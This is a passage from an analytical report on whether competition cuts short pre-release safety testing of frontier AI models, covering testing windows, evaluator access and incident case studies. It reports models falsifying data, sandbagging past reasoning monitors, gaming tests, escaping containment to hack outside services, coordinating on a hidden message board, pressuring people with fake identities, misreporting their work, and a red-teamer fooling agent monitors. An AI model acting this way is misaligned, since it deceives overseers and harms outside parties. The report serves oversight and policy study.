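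| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Checkpoints, from four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under a week | Early snapshot (AISI) | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Not stated | miclchen |
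| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | Three working days; one week | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | Near-final checkpoint, with visible reasoning | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Described in the first section | Anthropic's system card for the model, cited in the first section |
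| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September 2026 | AISI | None before release | None | Ticong |

The two accounts of o3 are compatible because METR was only one of several testers. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks would also match if OpenAI counted working days.

The documented testing periods are short, but they have not shrunk steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5 a year later, then fell to two weeks. Competition hardly eased in that year, so something else must also affect how long testers get. AISI's time with Claude models fell from about a week in late 2025 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and nothing for Mythos 5.1. However, Opus 4.6 came only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and AISI may have needed less time with a model closely related to one it already knew. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out of the testing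 of Mythos 5.1 after letting it test Mythos 5.

Of the testing windows since the start of 2025, only GPT-5's comes close to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR received its first checkpoint of the model 20 business days before the release, but it worked on the evaluation for three weeks, and it is unclear whether it had access until the release.

The table includes only releases for which someone published the length of the testing period. METR (2026), in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the versions and documents OpenAI provided but not how long it had them. Google has one row, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have none. If developers are more willing to publish long testing periods than short ones, the typical period is shorter than the table suggests. But evaluators who feel rushed have a reason to mention it, which would bias the record the other way. Models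 that no outsider tested are usually missing from the record. The lengths aren't strictly comparable, since some are in calendar days and others in working days, and some cover the time testers had access while others cover the time they spent working. Almost nothing is public about how long developers' own teams get.

### What fits into days, weeks and months

Charnock and colleagues argue that in a few days testers can run public benchmarks and try known attacks, which is usually enough to find the obvious faults. Such testing can miss some of a model's abilities, as METR's work on o1-preview shows. METR found that the model did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but said that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small improvements to the software around the model had raised its scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures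 looked fixable. If a model fails 40 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because a tool crashes, a tester who runs out of time to fix the tool will report a score of 60% for a model that could have scored 80%.

A short testing period can be a problem even when it allows many runs. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and ran one simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo said that because of this awareness and the short window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo would have needed time to invent situations that Astra did not recognise as tests.

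Seven months earlier, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic published this refusal, and a published refusal is more informative than a hurried test that finds no problems.

In two or three weeks, testers can repair broken tools and rerun failed tasks, but the developer may still have little time to respond to the results. METR gave its preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. Any fix also needs testing. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the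 broken state of government evals* (2026).

With more than 20 working days, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, debug them and repeat them often enough to reduce the role of chance. A well-prepared team can sometimes do part of this sooner. For Astra, AISI built a new simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. By the release, AISI had not established how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. It also had not finished testing whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

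Testers would still miss some problems even with much more time. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to.

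Cheating by a model can also make test results unreliable. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and more days of testing with the same tasks would not have solved the problem.

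### Shared connections, expensive tests and goodwill

Testers complained about time again in July 2026. Some said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, under a usage cap. As the first section calculated, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000. At 100 long runs a day, that takes a month. Two testers given the same number of days can therefore do very different amounts of testing, which the table above does not show. Apollo could run its task 10,000 times only because it had high-capacity access for two of its three days.

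Good tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead.

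Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short windows, limited access and cost of benchmarks all arise because developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". The terms of the Sol evaluation support this explanation, since they gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had understood OpenAI's review to cover only confidentiality and had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

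This makes it harder for an evaluator to demand two more weeks of testing, since the developer can decline to invite that evaluator next time. It doesn't prove that any evaluator has softened a finding.

### The pace of releases

Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper *Nikkei* that NDTV reported. The main American developers launched 10 to 12 or more, according to NDTV. Together, they launched more than one model per working day. An organisation that gave each American release a separate 20-day evaluation would need at least ten teams working at once.

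These counts overstate the testing burden because they include updates and variants that share most of their parts with an already tested model. OpenAI covered two such models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix added to Astra's system card on September 22. The counts also cover only one month, so they can't show whether the pace is rising.

The gaps between OpenAI's major models have shortened. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, with smaller updates in between. In 2026 it released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol around the end of June and Astra at the start of September. A 20-day testing window that began only once a model was finished would take up about four of the ten weeks between Sol and Astra. A developer that wants both long testing windows and frequent releases has to let testers in before the model is finished, and they then risk testing a different version from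 the one the public gets.

### Whether a shorter window means less testing

OpenAI responded to the *Financial Times* story by saying that automation lets it run more tests in less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". According to the Astra card, one part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That is almost 23 years on one chip, or just over eight days on a thousand. The figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models.

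Testers also need less time when they are prepared. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra, and OpenAI says that such firms have learned how its policies and safeguards operate by working on its models repeatedly. Unlike ordinary users, the four could also see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Testers with that knowledge and access may well achieve more in a week than they would in a month without it. None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

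Testers can also start before training ends. The red-teamers for GPT-4o worked with successive versions from early March 2024. A former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that it was bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, instead of the released model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. The dispute matters less when testers also get the finished model. METR received the final version of Sol and a version without some of its safety restrictions.

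The length of the window is a poor measure of the amount of testing. A company that doubles its computing power and halves the window may run just as many tests. But extra computing power helps mainly with work that can be done in parallel, such as trying thousands of known attacks. Finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix must happen in order, as must noticing that a model recognises a test and designing one it doesn't recognise. Short windows therefore leave less time for new tests and follow-up checks, which are the parts of an evaluation most likely to reveal something the developer did not expect.

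### Testing before a model goes to work inside the company

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Developers also use new models long before customers can. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, and Anthropic gave the model to selected outside partners in April.

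According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a team ran about 12 light assessments in parallel during the 24-hour review before this internal use, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. The assessments included attempts to make the model steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A day is very short compared with the periods in the table above, although a developer can watch its own staff's use closely and stop it quickly.

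Release still matters for misuse because the public cannot ask a model for help with a weapon until it has access to the model, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Outside testers who wait for the release may also find the model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

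Some evaluators have started working inside AI companies to assess dangers that arise there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR therefore judged that current models, whose reasoning developers can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

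The second visit was to OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also too much material to analyse themselves in that time, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

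Both visits examined the company's safeguards, which outsiders can hardly study remotely however long they have, but neither gave anyone more time to test a model before its release. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to do so on a continuing basis. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would let evaluators follow a model from training onwards instead of waiting for the developer to grant access before each release.

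## Incidents and delayed releases as case studies

Case studies can help show whether longer testing would have prevented a particular harm if they record what testers noticed, whom they told and why the company went ahead. The length of the testing window alone does not show this. Two well-documented failures happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and in July 2026 models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On other occasions OpenAI or Anthropic held a model back or stopped training.

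### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The update of April 24 and 25 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

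OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of people using the old one. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. But no test that fed into launch decisions measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

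The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI was judging the model partly by users' approval, which it had also partly trained the model to win. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

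Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but launched it because users had reacted well. It later described this as "the wrong call", without saying who made it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the expert testers' impressions.

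Running the same tests for another month would probably have produced more good scores. A few extra days might have been enough to write a test for flattery, but only if the testers' unease had prompted someone to do it. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival, so schedule pressure can only be inferred, weakly, from the pace of the updates. But the company was explaining its own mistake and had little reason to mention any hurry. It promised that bad behaviour could block future launches even when user ratings looked good.

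### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Many copies of the models, working as agents, escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and began to cooperate. They broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At Hugging Face they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

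Reports differ on when the attack on Hugging Face happened. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that it took place in early July. Two fuller accounts published on August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), put the main break-in several days later. The dates below come mainly from these two accounts.

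| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Axios |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI |
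| July 8 | With the service rebuilt, agents regain internet access during the resumed evaluations | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height | Forlini |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Forlini |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Forlini |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and staff begin stopping the evaluations | OpenAI |
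| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible | Forlini |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly | Forlini |

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the evaluations before the attack. The on-call staff traced the June alert to agents using the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the board existed or how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the damage they could see, and the evaluations resumed.

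In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day it wrote "should have". The Next Web went further with its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The headline's claim is plausible, since agents cannot continue an attack once the test they are running in has been stopped, but OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations in early July and then restarted them.

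No outsider has published an investigation of those earlier decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13, as Forlini reported. That left out what staff noticed in May, the alert in June and the response on July 5.

### The emailed warnings

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw messages containing the warnings, but its article does not make clear whether it also read the reply or heard about it from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

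The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response, according to the full article, which DT Next carried. In the statements the article quotes, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. Pusateri said OpenAI took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and was improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster".

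This is much better evidence of schedule pressure than anything in the GPT-4o case, but its connection to the attack is less direct. The model that did most of the damage was a research model with no launch date to meet, because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI had already released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The executives' answer may still have mattered, because a company that will not slow down to add monitoring for one model may have none in place when it tests the next. The article gives no dates for the emails, so they may have come before or after the first signs of trouble in May.

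### Whether more time would have prevented the attack

This attack came from the testing itself, so extending the same evaluation would not have prevented it and would have given agents more opportunities to do harm. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

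OpenAI ran the evaluations without supervision, although it already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. When it later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

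That replay favors the monitors, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on June 27 let the evaluation continue.

Haste could still help explain why the monitors were missing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and a company racing to release has other uses for that computing power. But OpenAI has not said that cost or speed was the reason. It says its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered most dangerous, so it may have misjudged where the danger was.

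### Claude Mythos Preview and the first pauses at OpenAI

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Because the restriction was voluntary, the company could reverse it at any time. Two months earlier, it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

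A limited release is easier for a company to bear than a full delay because it keeps some customers and learns from their use. The amount of revenue Anthropic gave up is not public. Its case also provides little evidence about testing time, because Anthropic restricted who could use the model instead of withholding it from everyone while testing continued.

OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, then suspended it after their use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. It used the failures to build new tests, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). More time with the old tests might not have exposed these problems, which appeared only when staff gave the model real work.

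OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August under a written rule. Once the company determined on August 7 that the model might be at the Critical level, its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily informed the White House of the delay.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training and tests continued. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on August 28. It released Astra six days later, only 27 days after the August 7 assessment. OpenAI had not announced a launch date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

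OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to resume in mid-August. Sol was already on the market, so OpenAI still had a leading product while training of its successors was paused.

Four days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore slowed down with no assurance that its closest rival would do the same, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported. Several of the race models in the second section predict that a company in this position would not slow down.

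Those models usually leave out competition for staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke. Freedman's explanation is credible, but it is an outsider's opinion, and some of those people may have left for reasons other than safety. The framework's rule, the embarrassment of the July attack and concern about losing staff were all reasons to pause, so it is impossible to tell from this case which would have been enough alone.

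### The pause of September 2026

On September 20, a model that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline reached the internet and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. This was a fairer test of the new monitoring than the replay of the July attack, because nobody had adjusted the monitors for this incident.

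OpenAI said the pause that followed lasted from September 20 to October 1, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In its earlier announcement, on September 25, OpenAI said it had first stopped the affected run and then decided to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause therefore lasted at most 11 days and possibly only about six.

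ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running throughout the pause, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so OpenAI could keep earning money from its existing models while it repaired the training system. It did lose the affected training run, which it decided not to restart.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily have used without the monitors detecting it. This is the best evidence in these cases that waiting can uncover faults, although the benefit came from a new and expensive search rather than from running the old tests for longer.

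### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on September 28 that it would not. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

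Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor as head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work. It was less likely than before to become lazy when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

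OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts about the model's behaviour. Seventeen months later, it withheld a model mainly because of its behaviour. In the later case, testers checked for the right fault and found it before launch, and their findings changed the decision. There is no sign that they needed an unusually long testing period to find it.

The company also had other models to sell. It had released three GPT-6 models in September and said that more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company in that position loses less by withholding an update than one whose best product has fallen behind. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases, but it did not estimate the cost of the delay.

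OpenAI announced the decision three days after disclosing the September pause. The next day, it held its annual developer conference and *The New York Times* published its story about the ignored warnings. OpenAI might have been less strict if it had been getting less public attention. Neither Rai nor Mint gives test scores for the model, so readers cannot judge how far it fell short. Bad results do not always stop a launch. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

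### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Journalists and investigators studied the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack because something had gone wrong. Suppose developers rush 80 of every 100 releases, and 5% of both rushed and unrushed releases cause an incident. Four of the five incidents would then follow a rushed release, and someone who studied only those five might blame haste, although it made no difference in this example. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would need to know how many of the other 95 releases were rushed.

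Delayed releases are also hard to study. OpenAI announced its pauses, but a developer that spends two more weeks on testing without announcing it may leave no public record of the delay. Since OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody knows whether the model would have caused serious harm.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems, according to Beijing Business Today. AI developers rarely disclose how many tests had no reported incidents. The figures work out to about one incident per 47,000 runs, if the reviewers found every incident. This isn't a rate per model or per release, and it doesn't separate hurried evaluations from unhurried ones, so it can't show whether haste made incidents more common.

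### Similar incidents at other developers

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing. In Anthropic's three incidents, an outside partner had set up the tests with faulty network isolation. Axios notes that the models did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. Meta's model got online through an independent testing company's mistake and then hacked another organisation's system, according to a news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026).

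Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told *The New York Times* that this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", caused by very bad security and sloppy training. He added that other companies were not much better. According to DT Next, OpenAI had the largest known number of such incidents. That might also be because it ran more tests or looked harder for problems afterwards.

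Haste at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation, because incidents also happened elsewhere. Competition could still be a cause, since all four developers are racing one another and could all have neglected the same precautions. But all four also gave increasingly capable models difficult hacking tasks in environments that were less secure than the testers believed, which could happen without a race. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to launch, had its own incident when a Mythos model it was testing created fake online identities to pressure people into accepting malicious code.

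## What insiders, surveys and company policies say about competition

Most release decisions lead to no incident that anyone could investigate. People who work at AI developers see these launches as well as the ones that go wrong, and some say competition makes their employers less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI also say in their safety frameworks that some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do.

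### Staff who resigned

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards until the autumn of 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In early October he explained his resignation in *The Atlantic*, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

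Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems get more powerful. In the passages People Matters quoted, he wanted AI developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

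Robinson was well placed to know what evidence OpenAI had at each launch, since his job was to describe it. But news reports of his article quote no example of a test that OpenAI dropped or a deadline that it brought forward. He also blamed a culture of very confident people who expect to solve problems as they come up, and a company like that might hurry even if it had no competitors.

OpenAI answered that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In the previous two weeks, it had paused training and held back a model. The September pause came after a model had reached the internet, which fits Robinson's description, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests it ran before release.

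Other people who left had different complaints. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). He now works for Anthropic. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher named Sharma left after feeling constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned in September and accused them of gambling with people's lives, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Hitzig objected to commercial pressure, which a company can face even without competitors, and Sharma's remark is too vague to link to competition.

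Resignation letters are a biased sample, because contented employees do not write them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because employees who stay could lose their jobs by speaking out. Mint reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Silence from current employees would be stronger evidence that they have no concerns if they were clearly free to talk. Anthropic promises in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

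### The July 2026 appeal

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI developers published an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The appeal states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

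Some of them added comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces from the appeal's website. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams rushing every few months to prevent new dangers.

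The commenters, who held three different jobs at two companies, came close to saying that competition cuts testing short, but their comments were brief and general. Hadfield gave no example of a corner being cut, and wrote in the same comment that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Wolverton gave an impression of the whole industry, which a software engineer at one company can know only in part.

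By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. These figures can't replace a survey, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, not seen the appeal or preferred to keep quiet. A survey could ask a random sample of testers which planned tests they had dropped before the last launch, and why.

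Signing may not have taken much courage either, since the signers were mostly agreeing with their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the appeal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Critics suspect that the employers were acting in their own interest. Slowing the whole industry would tend to keep the companies with the most signers in the lead, and they could afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than a start-up could. A company that warns of its own product's enormous power is also advertising it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained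 that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Even one of the signers, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

The commercial motive is real, but the critics have one too. Meta had just joined Nvidia and Microsoft in a campaign for freely downloadable models, which a brake on AI development might restrict. A commercial motive also doesn't explain why 267 people signed the appeal anonymously, or why others gave up well-paid jobs. It does make the appeal less trustworthy when company leaders say that competition prevents them from slowing down, because they are admitting to the pressure but also giving themselves an excuse.

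### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW published the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment first.

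Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI that improves itself.

A reasonable argument for the new arrangement is that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed, whereas a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. The argument against it is that these specialists now work inside the teams that ship the product, so they may feel more pressure to meet the launch date, and nobody with a remit wider than a single subject has to judge the whole model. TNW notes that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, one for superalignment and one for AGI readiness.

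Neither account shows that a rival prompted the change. OpenAI called it streamlining. The change came shortly before the planned share sale, while Altman was telling staff to drop what he called side quests. TNW suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself, and later announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. This is mildly reassuring about the new structure, but it doesn't show that the tests behind those decisions were as thorough as the old team's would have been.

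### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that implied promise when it took effect on February 24, 2026. The table draws on the new text and on a comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI.

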